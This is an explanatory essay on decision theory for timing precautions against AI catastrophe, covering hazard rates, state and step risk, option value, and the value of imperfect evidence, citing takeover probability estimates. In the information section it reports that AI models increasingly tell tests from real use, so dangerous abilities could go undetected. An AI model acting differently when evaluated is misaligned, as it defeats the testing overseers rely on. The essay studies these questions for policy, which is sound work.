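# Act Now or Wait? Decision Theory and Game Theory for an Uncertain Future AI Risk

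## What is being decided and how a future risk is valued

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers now apply it to the timing of precautions against a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. He is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable systems. Others think such dangers are remote, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. A decision-maker can pay for precautions now, on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

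### Who chooses, and what they can do

Economists usually assume that a social planner makes the choice. This is an imagined single decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), for instance, the planner decides how much consumption a society should give up to make new technologies less dangerous. The nearest real counterpart is a government. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies. It could order a temporary halt to improving the most capable models. It could set minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research. It could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Or it could cap the risk that each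 company may run per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

A laboratory can also make this decision itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would not start training its next model before January 2027. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the delay is at least six weeks, and the company denies that any security incident prompted it. OpenAI, a competitor, argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or company. The calculation depends on who decides, because a laboratory that stops bears all of its own lost revenue, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The laboratory may therefore reject a precaution that a planner would take.

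A precaution here is any step that lowers the risk but uses resources or gives up benefits. Restraint means slowing, pausing or forbidding the development or deployment of AI. Preparation means building defences, such as safety research or competent public institutions, without slowing AI. Anthropic did some of each, since La Nación also reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from improving models to safety and security work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that restraint can provide the time safety work needs at every stage of development, even if AI systems do most of that work. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose restraint today with little set-up, but that preparation would make restraint less burdensome and more effective.

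The decision-maker does not know whether the risk is real, and estimates of it vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists several. One, which the AI Futures Project picked for a worked example, is a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it outdoes top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are answers to different questions, but the range still matters because a decision that is easy if the risk is 75 percent may be hard if it is 5 percent.

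The date and the size of the loss are also unknown. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that would cause at least several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Nobody knows how well the precautions work either. Gan points out that no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

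### Two opposite ways to wait

A company deciding whether to launch an AI system waits by holding the system back, while a government deciding whether to restrain AI waits by letting development continue. The advice "when in doubt, wait" can therefore be used to argue for or against a moratorium, depending on whether it is given to the company or the government.

When Anthropic postponed a training run, it was waiting to build. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also considers waiting to build, and tries to work out how long a delay would be best for people now alive. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) instead recommends waiting to restrain. It argues that governments should avoid strict regulation for now, because governments predict new technologies badly and their rules are hard to reverse. But it recommends that they start recruiting experts, setting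 up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers at once, because this preparation takes years.

A government can defend each kind of waiting as a way to preserve option value, the value of being able to decide later. But models improve while it waits, and it may face a worse situation when it decides.

### Probability, loss and date

The simplest way to measure an uncertain harm is by its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its size. A one-in-five chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 20. This treats the gamble as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 20, which is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of separate policies. It is more disputable for a single catastrophe, after which there may be no further rounds for luck to even out.

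A precaution is worth the expected loss it removes, which is usually only part of the total. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what builders and governments do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer in repeated rounds) with 272 participants. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at 9 percent if governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, down from 17 percent under business as usual. On these estimates, the efforts are worth 8 percent of the loss a catastrophe would cause, and crediting them with the full 17 percent would overstate their value.

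When the stakes are large enough, even a small chance of success can justify the expense. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should pay for preparation even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted, because a 5 percent chance of improving such a major transition is worth many times the cost. The argument works for preparation because preparation mostly costs money, whereas restraint also delays the benefits of AI, which may be very large too.

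Harms also differ in when they arrive. Economists discount later harms, which means that they multiply them by a factor below one that shrinks with distance in time. The present value of a possible future loss is then

present value = probability × loss × 1/(1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the loss. At 3 percent a year, a one-in-five chance of losing 100 in ten years has a present value of about 14.9 instead of 20. One reason to discount is that resources not spent today can be invested and grow. Another is plain impatience, a preference for good things sooner, and this is harder to defend when the people who would suffer the later harm are not the people choosing.

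A high discount rate shrinks the distant benefits of AI as well as the distant catastrophe, so it does not always favour pressing ahead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction from a planner's standpoint, finds that a higher rate of impatience is a "double-edged sword" in the cases where the trade-off is close.

### Hazard rates

The formula above needs a date, and for AI there is none. Models of catastrophe therefore often use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. (In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, as in much of risk management, a "hazard" is instead a source of harm.) Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

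P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because a later month's hazard matters only if the world has got through the earlier months. The difference is slight for small hazards but substantial for large ones. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

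The present value of a loss L at an unknown date is L × λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is a constant yearly hazard rate and ρ is the yearly discount rate, both in continuous time. With a hazard of 1 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the chooser should count a quarter of the loss. Without discounting, the whole loss counts, because a constant hazard makes it certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite.

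### State risk, step risk and the effect of slowing down

How restraint affects the cumulative hazard depends on the hazard's source. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, such as having a certain AI model in use. Step risk comes from moving to a more capable system, no matter how quickly that happens. Nick Bostrom popularized the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

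Take invented numbers. A company spends ten months at one level of capability, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and then moves to the next level at a step hazard of 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, a probability of about 18 percent. If the company takes twenty months over the same advance, the state part doubles and the step part stays where it was. The total is 0.3, a probability of about 26 percent. Gan writes this in general form, with F for the level of capability, h(F) for the state hazard per month at that level and k(F) for the step hazard per unit of capability gained:

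H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability at F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Speed appears only in the first integral. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so on this accounting alone it increases total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same arithmetic for state risk to argue for faster technological progress. Moving faster along a given path of technologies cuts the time spent at each dangerous level. If the path leads to safety, speed raises the chance of getting there, and if it does not, catastrophe comes anyway. They acknowledge that this argument requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. In their counterexample, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², because protective measures improve with time regardless of how fast technology advances. The total hazard is finite if technology grows in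 proportion to 1 + t raised to a power below one, but infinite if the power is above one. Accelerating from the first growth path to the second therefore makes catastrophe certain.

AI safety research may be partly a protective measure of this sort. Slower development gives researchers more time before each level of capability arrives, and their findings can reduce both state and step risk. In the invented case above, if the extra ten months of research came early enough to halve both hazards, the total would be 0.15 and the probability about 14 percent, lower than with no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about slowing down because they estimate these facts differently.

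In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a full pause, unlike a slowdown, stops step hazard while it lasts. State hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first models are not very dangerous, and the year's research cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work. But the scenario does show how much the danger of pausing can depend on timing. State hazard is about 0.002 a month at the start and 0.6 a month at the end, when even a one-month pause would be very dangerous.

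Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk and counts other natural and man-made risks, such as asteroid strikes, as state risks that accumulate while humanity waits. The natural part is tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the probability of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. People disagree about the man-made part. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his book that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. The summary also records a dissent based on the "Great Filter", the conjecture that something stops nearly all life from spreading through space.

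### A two-date example

A small example makes it easier to consider each later complication separately. It has two dates, now and later. An AI risk is real with probability 0.2. If it is real and nobody averts it, it causes a loss of 100. Taking a precaution prevents this loss completely but itself causes a loss of 12. The units are arbitrary, and there is no discounting.

| | Cost if the risk is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
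|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

If the only choice is now or never, the chooser should act now, which saves 8 on average. With the two costs held fixed, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.12. That includes Samotsvety's estimate of 25 percent but not the researchers' medians of 5 to 10 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, acting now is no longer worthwhile if the loss is more than about 17 years away.

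But the choice is seldom limited to acting now or never. The chooser might keep the 12 for now and act at the second date, if the precaution still works by then. Waiting might also bring evidence about whether the risk is real. Such evidence would have some value, because in four cases out of five the risk is not real and spending the 12 achieves nothing.

The table also leaves out how rivals would respond, which partly determines what restraint achieves. If the United States slowed its AI companies, Chinese companies might carry on, or they might slow too, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if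 it limited its companies' computing power or their use of AI in research.

A decision becomes a game when the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose, and each party takes this into account. A party then cannot find its best action from the probability of the risk and the size of the loss alone, because the others' choices depend on what they expect it to do.

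## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The two-date example has so far left out the chance to act later, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis tends to undervalue. Arrow and Fisher made this point about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

### Preserve now, decide later

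Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now, or preserve it now and decide again later. Development is permanent. The owner does not yet know how valuable the land will be in either state, but will know by the second date. Write B₁(0) for the first period's benefit from preserving the land and B₁(1) for the benefit from developing it. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the same benefits in the second period, where θ stands for whatever the owner has yet to learn. Developing now is worth

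B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Preserving now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner first learns θ and then picks the better use. An analyst who forgets about learning picks the use that looks better on today's estimates, and so credits preservation with only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

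This figure can never exceed the correct one, because choosing after learning the facts does at least as well on average as choosing before. The difference between the two is the quasi-option value. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) interprets it as the value of information to someone who has so far refrained from developing.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a project that costs 1 and then pays either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. It breaks even on average, so someone who expects to learn nothing more is indifferent between investing and not investing. But if they will learn the outcome before a second chance to invest, they can wait and invest only if the project will succeed, for a gain of 1 with probability one half. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5, less a discount for the delay. This holds even for someone who is not averse to risk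 and cares only about the average payoff.

The argument has several premises. One choice must be harder to undo than the other, because an owner who could restore the land at no cost would lose nothing by developing it at once. The chooser must be unsure which choice is better. Evidence that could change the decision must arrive before the later decision, while the chooser can still act on it. The model also assumes learning by waiting, in which evidence comes with time while the scale of the activity stays fixed, so the owner learns while the land is undeveloped. Learning by doing, in which evidence comes only from building or using the thing, would give the owner a reason to start.

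Even when all of this is true, it establishes only one advantage of waiting, which the chooser must still weigh against the disadvantages. The model also treats development as all or nothing. Hanemann cautions that some of the conclusions need to be modified when development can be partial, just as AI can be slowed to different degrees.

In AI policy, the argument can favor either waiting to launch a system or waiting to restrain one. If a company cannot recall a system after launch, launching is like developing the land, and the bonus goes to delaying the launch. But a precaution is also like developing the land if the government cannot recover what it spends or gives up on it, and in that case the bonus goes to delaying the precaution. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to show which choice is harder to undo.

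### The opportunity to invest

Finance had a parallel theory, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought to a wide audience in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, and the value of that option is part of the cost of investing.

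Their example, as Fisher retells it, is a factory that will make one widget a year forever. The firm knows this year's price, but next year the price will rise or fall and then stay at its new level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 1,000, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the price is 100 now and will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances. Building now brings in 100 this year and an average of 100 in every later year. That income is worth 1,100 today, so the firm expects a profit of 100. The usual rule is to build whenever the expected profit is positive.

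If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen, in which case it earns 150 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 650. The price has a one-half chance of rising, so after a year's discounting, waiting is worth 295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

### Waiting in the two-date example

In the two-date example, waiting means letting AI development continue and postponing the precaution against the risk. Suppose the chooser learns between the two dates whether the risk is real. Acting now costs 12 whether or not it is. If the precaution works equally well at the second date, waiting costs 12 only if the risk is real, which has a one-in-five chance, so the average cost of waiting is 2.4.

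That comparison is too generous to waiting, because a real harm may become unavoidable before the chooser learns of it. Let h be the probability of this, given that the risk is real. (It is a plain probability for the whole interval, not a hazard rate per month.) The expected cost of waiting is then

0.2 × [100h + 12(1 − h)] = 2.4 + 17.6h.

This is below 12 as long as h is below 9.6/17.6, or about 0.55. The chooser should therefore wait unless a real harm is more likely than not to become impossible to prevent in the meantime.

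The result depends heavily on the assumption that none of the 12 can be recovered. Suppose the chooser recovers half of it whenever the risk turns out not to be real. For example, a government might lift a restriction, and companies might then recover some of their losses. The average loss from acting now is then 12 − 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the break-even value of h falls to 4.8/17.6, or about 0.27.

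In general, let p be the probability that the risk is real, L the loss, C the cost of the precaution and s the share of that cost that the chooser recovers if the risk is unreal. Waiting is better than acting now if

h < (1 − p)(1 − s)C / [p(L − C)].

With L = 100 and C = 12, the break-even values of h are as follows.

| Probability that the risk is real | Break-even h, nothing recovered | Break-even h, half recovered |
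|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | wait at any h | wait at any h |
| 0.10 | wait at any h | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The probabilities cover most of the estimates in the previous section, but the costs are invented, so we can't use the table to decide when anyone should act. It shows that people who disagree about p will also disagree about how high the chance of being too late must be before waiting is a mistake. If p is 75 percent, a one-in-twenty chance is enough.

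### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists use the word "option" for two quantities that can differ widely. The quasi-option value used in environmental economics measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much someone gains from being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two are not equivalent, contrary to Fisher's argument, and Traeger derived the general relation between them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

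If h = 0.3 and costs cannot be recovered, waiting costs 2.4 + 5.28 = 7.68. A chooser who must act now or never does best by acting now, which costs 12. The option value is the difference, 4.32.

For the quasi-option value, the comparison is with someone who waits and learns nothing about whether the risk is real, though they can see if the harm has already become unavoidable. That happens with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and costs 6 on average. In the other 94 percent of cases this person takes the precaution at the second date, for an average cost of 11.28. The total is 17.28, and the quasi-option value is 17.28 − 7.68 = 9.6. This is also 0.8 × 12, the money that a better-informed chooser saves by not guarding against an unreal risk. (If the person could not see that the harm had become unavoidable, they would sometimes pay for a useless precaution, and the quasi-option value would be 10.32.)

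Traeger shows how to use the quasi-option value in a decision. The chooser should act now only if the net present value of acting now instead of never is greater than the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything. In the example, the simple option value is 20 − 17.28 = 2.72. The net present value of acting now is 20 − 12 = 8, which is less than 9.6 + 2.72 = 12.32, so the chooser should wait. The margin is again 4.32.

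A positive quasi-option value does not by itself show that waiting is right. If h is 0.6, waiting loses 12.96, so the chooser should act now. The quasi-option value is still 7.04, because information would be useful to someone who had mistakenly waited, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero. Someone who argues for delay because the world will learn a lot in the next few years is citing a quasi-option value and still has to compare it with the loss from acting late.

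### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, studied the same problem to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derives the rule that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the two-date example, the cost of delay is 17.6h, and the precaution has a 0.8 probability of being a mistake of size 12. The rule is therefore to act now if 17.6h exceeds 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which gives the same break-even point as before.

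This rule does not include good news. The published version of 1983 contains what economists call the "bad news principle", which Maoz (2004) restates in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. Given the current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the bad news might be, because the firm collects the profits from good news whether it invests now or after the news arrives. If the good price in the widget example is raised from 150 to 1,500, the expected profit from building now rises from 100 to 6,850, but waiting is still better by the same 195. If the good price stays at 150 and the bad price is raised from 50 to 90, the firm should build at once.

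For someone considering a precaution, the "bad news" is that the risk is unreal and the money wasted, and the "good news" is that the catastrophe is real and the precaution will avert it. If h is zero, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison. A loss of 1,000 gives no more reason to hurry than a loss of 100, because someone who waits will still avert it. But if there is any chance of being too late, the size of the loss matters again. In the two-date example, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the break-even h from 0.55 to about 0.05. Enormous stakes are therefore a reason to take the precaution at some point, but they are a reason to take it now only when combined with a claim about h.

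The same principle applies to a company that could launch an AI system today or test it for another six months. It should compare the benefits lost in those six months with the chance that the tests would reveal a dangerous mistake, multiplied by the harm that mistake would cause. The size of the eventual benefits does not matter if they will still be available after the delay, but they may not be, for example if a rival launches first.

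Bernanke adds that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Likewise, if another year will bring no better evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, even great uncertainty about the danger is no reason to wait that long.

### The harm and the cost of preventing it

Environmental economists first used the irreversibility argument in favour of conservation, but precautions have irreversible costs too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that irreversible costs and irreversible damage affect the timing of policy in opposite ways. Money that a power company spends on equipment to clean its exhaust is sunk, which is a reason to wait for better evidence before requiring it. Damage to an ecosystem can be permanent, so preventing it brings a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act before the evidence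 is complete. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it may favour a policy too much or too little.

Pindyck's main model is about a pollutant that builds up in the environment and slowly disperses. Society can pay a sunk cost once to end the emissions. The harm done by each unit of pollution drifts randomly over time, so society keeps learning about it but never knows its future course. Without uncertainty or irreversibility, society should act when the present value of the harm from one more unit of emissions per year reaches the cost of preventing it. With them, the harm has to reach a higher threshold, which is the ordinary one multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

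γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how strongly the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4 percent and yearly fluctuations of 20 percent, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary threshold. With fluctuations of 40 percent, the multiple is about 3.7.

These large premiums for waiting do not automatically carry over to AI, because in this version of the model a policy stops all further emissions no matter how late it is adopted. The permanence of pollution lowers the ordinary threshold but does not change the multiple. If a catastrophe can become unavoidable during the delay, as it can in the two-date example when h is above zero, the multiple no longer gives the right answer.

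Other economists have found that the balance between the two irreversibilities depends on the case. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the tension between emitting less today to avoid irreversible damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid equipment that proves useless. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, as Pindyck summarises it, faster learning is a reason to cut emissions more at the start if the policy has no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, the effect can go either way.

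*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming fails the sufficient conditions of Larry Epstein's 1980 theorem, which economists had used to decide how the prospect of better information should affect policy now. Some economists had inferred from the literature that this prospect calls for stricter climate policy. The paper's result leaves that question open, without proving that policy should be looser.

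For AI, the balance depends on the precaution. A government can lift a pause on development, but people cannot recover the benefits they missed while it lasted. Preparation also has sunk costs, though some of what it buys stays useful even if the original worry proves groundless. A secure testing laboratory, for instance, could still check AI systems for ordinary faults. An OECD guide describes spending as irreversible when it goes on equipment with only one use, with a fishing fleet as the usual example. By that test, a safety technique that works for only one AI design is more of a sunk cost than a staff of trained inspectors.

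The chooser can also make a precaution easier to undo. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* uses a model of climate and the economy, and suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility. In the two-date example, making the precaution easier to undo raises the recoverable share s, and so lowers the h at which acting now becomes better.

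*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes two thresholds that guide policy under both irreversibilities, one environmental and one economic. The corresponding worry about AI is that the harm may become unavoidable before the evidence is strong enough to justify the expense of preventing it. In that case, a government that looked only at the economic threshold would act too late.

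### The option not to pass a law

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the theory to argue against hurried legislation. He answers the complaint that government is slow and AI companies are fast by saying that legislators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can regulate now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. If they pass a law too early, they may regulate the wrong thing and give up the flexibility to do better. The value of that flexibility should therefore count against any new AI bill.

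He thinks existing laws would still apply to AI while governments wait to regulate it. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He thinks the federal government, not the states, should handle speculative risks. On existential risks, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention".

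This is a reasonable use of the theory for many ordinary harms. If a company's hiring software turns out to discriminate, courts can award damages and a legislature can write a better rule the next year. The loss is limited, and the delay seldom makes it impossible to remedy. Regulators will also know more after a few hundred real complaints than they could have guessed in advance.

The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe. Rinehart assumes that a premature law is hard to correct, but he does not say how hard, and the two-date example shows how much this matters. Winter and Bullock agree with him that rules are hard to reverse, but a law that expires unless the legislature renews it would be much easier to undo.

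AI keeps advancing while a government waits for evidence before restraining it. Some of that evidence comes from the release of more capable systems, so waiting adds to the danger that the government is trying to learn about. Detecting a harm helps only if someone can still do something about it. At h = 1, every real harm becomes unavoidable before anyone detects it, so waiting leads to a loss of 20 in the two-date example, the same as never acting.

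The slowness of government, which is Rinehart's starting point, also reduces the value of waiting. The interval that determines h ends when a precaution takes effect, which may be long after the evidence arrives. Suppose a real harm has a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a month of becoming unavoidable. If evidence takes two years and the government can act the same day, h is 1 − e^(−0.48), or about 0.38, and the government should wait. If passing a law and putting it into force takes two more years, h is about 0.62, and the government should act now.

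Rinehart acknowledges that legislators' flexibility also has a drawback for companies, who experience it as regulatory uncertainty. By Bernanke's reasoning, a company may put off an irreversible investment until it knows the rules. Rinehart thinks this uncertainty is why large technology companies ask for federal legislation, but also thinks a bad law passed in a hurry could leave everyone worse off.

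### When the option lapses

The most familiar reply to the case for waiting comes from David Collingridge, who studied the politics of technology. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes his dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, car makers had already designed engines around leaded petrol by the time people worried seriously about the lead.

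AI could become entrenched in similar ways. Hospitals and banks may reorganise their work around AI systems and lose the staff who could manage without them. Companies with large revenues from AI can lobby against restrictions. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies.

Still, a rising cost does not always justify acting early. Suppose that the precaution in the two-date example still works at the second date but costs more. The chooser who waits bears this higher cost only if the risk proves real, so waiting remains the better choice until the cost exceeds 12/0.2 = 60, five times the original. In general, the cost can rise by a factor of up to 1/p before the chooser should act now. Someone who puts the probability at 75 percent should act now if the cost will rise by more than a third, while someone who puts it at 20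 percent can accept considerable entrenchment as long as later control remains possible. Published weights are a harder case because they may make later control impossible.

The dilemma applies to rules too. Companies organise themselves around a regulation, and the officials and lawyers who administer it gain an interest in keeping it. A government that restrains AI early, on poor evidence, may later find a mistaken rule hard to repeal.

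Postponing a decision creates a real option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites three that Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal set out in 2004: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a meaningful decision to make then. A government that postpones an AI law does not automatically meet them. Its right to act later is credible only if it will still have the legal power, technical staff and political support to do so. The later decision is meaningful only if some evidence would persuade the government to restrain AI. If legislators cannot say what that evidence would be, they do not in practice have an option.

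The limit on losses is the hardest condition to meet. The buyer of a financial option can lose no more than its price, but a government that waits to restrain AI may suffer the whole catastrophe. A company that waits to launch a system usually comes closer, since it stands to lose revenue and perhaps its place in the market. The comparison with financial options therefore fits a company's decision to delay a launch better than a government's decision to delay restrictions.

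Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, wrote his model for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. They can deploy it fully now, wait, or run a pilot, which costs less than full deployment and builds skills they can use later. If uncertainty about future AI grows but the average forecast stays the same, the pilot and waiting both become more valuable, while the value of deploying now doesn't change. But the pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. A government could also pay for the capacity to pause AI before deciding whether to pause it, and this would be better than waiting only if the capacity were worth more than it cost.

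## Information: when it helps and what it costs to obtain

The case for waiting in the two-date example assumed perfect evidence about whether the risk was real. Evidence about AI is rarely that good. Companies test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that reliable testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Whether to wait for evidence depends on how good it will be and when it will come.

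### Accuracy and arrival date

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing a piece of evidence before deciding than by deciding without it. It is positive only if the evidence might change the decision. If a government would restrain AI regardless of a study's results, the study has no value for that decision.

In the two-date example, waiting means postponing the precaution while AI development continues. With perfect evidence, no recoverable costs and a 0.3 chance (h) that a real harm becomes unavoidable during the wait, waiting cost 7.68 on average, against 12 for acting now. The next case replaces the perfect evidence with a test that is right four times in five, whether or not the risk is real. The chooser takes the precaution after a positive result and does nothing after a negative one.

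| What happens | Probability | Cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real harm becomes unavoidable before the test | 0.060 | 100 | 6.00 |
| The risk is real and the test detects it | 0.112 | 12 | 1.34 |
| The risk is real and the test misses it | 0.028 | 100 | 2.80 |
| The risk is unreal and the test gives a false alarm | 0.160 | 12 | 1.92 |
| The risk is unreal and the test is negative | 0.640 | 0 | 0 |
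| Total | 1 | | 12.06 |

Waiting is now slightly worse than acting at once. (As before, the chooser can see if the harm has already become unavoidable, and so never takes a useless precaution.) Someone who waited and learned nothing would face an average cost of 17.28. The test reduces that by 5.22, a little over half of the 9.6 that perfect evidence would save, but this does not quite make up for the danger of the delay.

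The chooser should wait for the test if it would be right more than about 80.3 percent of the time. Below about 56 percent accuracy, the test would be worthless, because the chooser would do better to take the precaution even after a negative result.

The arrival date matters as much as the accuracy. In the earlier example, a real harm has a 2 percent chance per month of becoming unavoidable. At that rate, perfect evidence is worth waiting for only if the chooser can act on it within about 39 months. For the test that is right four times in five, the limit is about 17 months.

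If the result of the same imperfect test were available today, the expected cost would be 7.84, well below 12. A free and immediate test can't make a lone decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. The harm comes from waiting for the result, so spending money on better tests can be worthwhile even when waiting for the current ones is not.

### Does better evidence later mean less precaution now?

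If scientific knowledge will soon improve, we should do less today in some cases and more in others. Larry Epstein's 1980 theorem gives conditions for each, but the simplest model of global warming turned out not to satisfy them.

Let x be the amount of precaution taken today, and let π be the chooser's later belief, after seeing the evidence, that the risk is real. Let V(x, π) be the best result the chooser can then expect, and let Vₓ(x, π) be its slope in x. This slope is the later benefit of having taken slightly more precaution. Epstein's condition is:

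- if Vₓ(x, π) is convex in π, more informative evidence calls for at least as much precaution today;
- if Vₓ(x, π) is concave in π, more informative evidence calls for at most as much precaution today.

One source of evidence is more informative than another if adding random errors to the first could reproduce the second. Better evidence leaves the chooser surer one way or the other, so it spreads out the beliefs they may end up with, without changing the average of those beliefs. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers it. So if the slope is convex, better evidence raises the average later benefit of precaution, and the chooser should take more precaution. The result also requires V to be smooth and concave in x. If the slope is neither convex nor concave, the theorem does not determine whether better evidence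 calls for more or less precaution.

The two-date example shows where the shapes come from. The precaution there is all or nothing, so the slope becomes the difference between how well off the chooser is later if they act now and if they don't, leaving aside what they paid. The example has three versions, depending on whether the chooser can still act at the second date and whether they can lift the precaution then and recover 6.

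| Can the chooser still act later? | Can they recover 6? | Later benefit of having acted now | Shape | Better evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | the smaller of 12 and 100π | Concave | Less precaution now |
| No | Yes | the larger of 6 and 100π | Convex | More precaution now |
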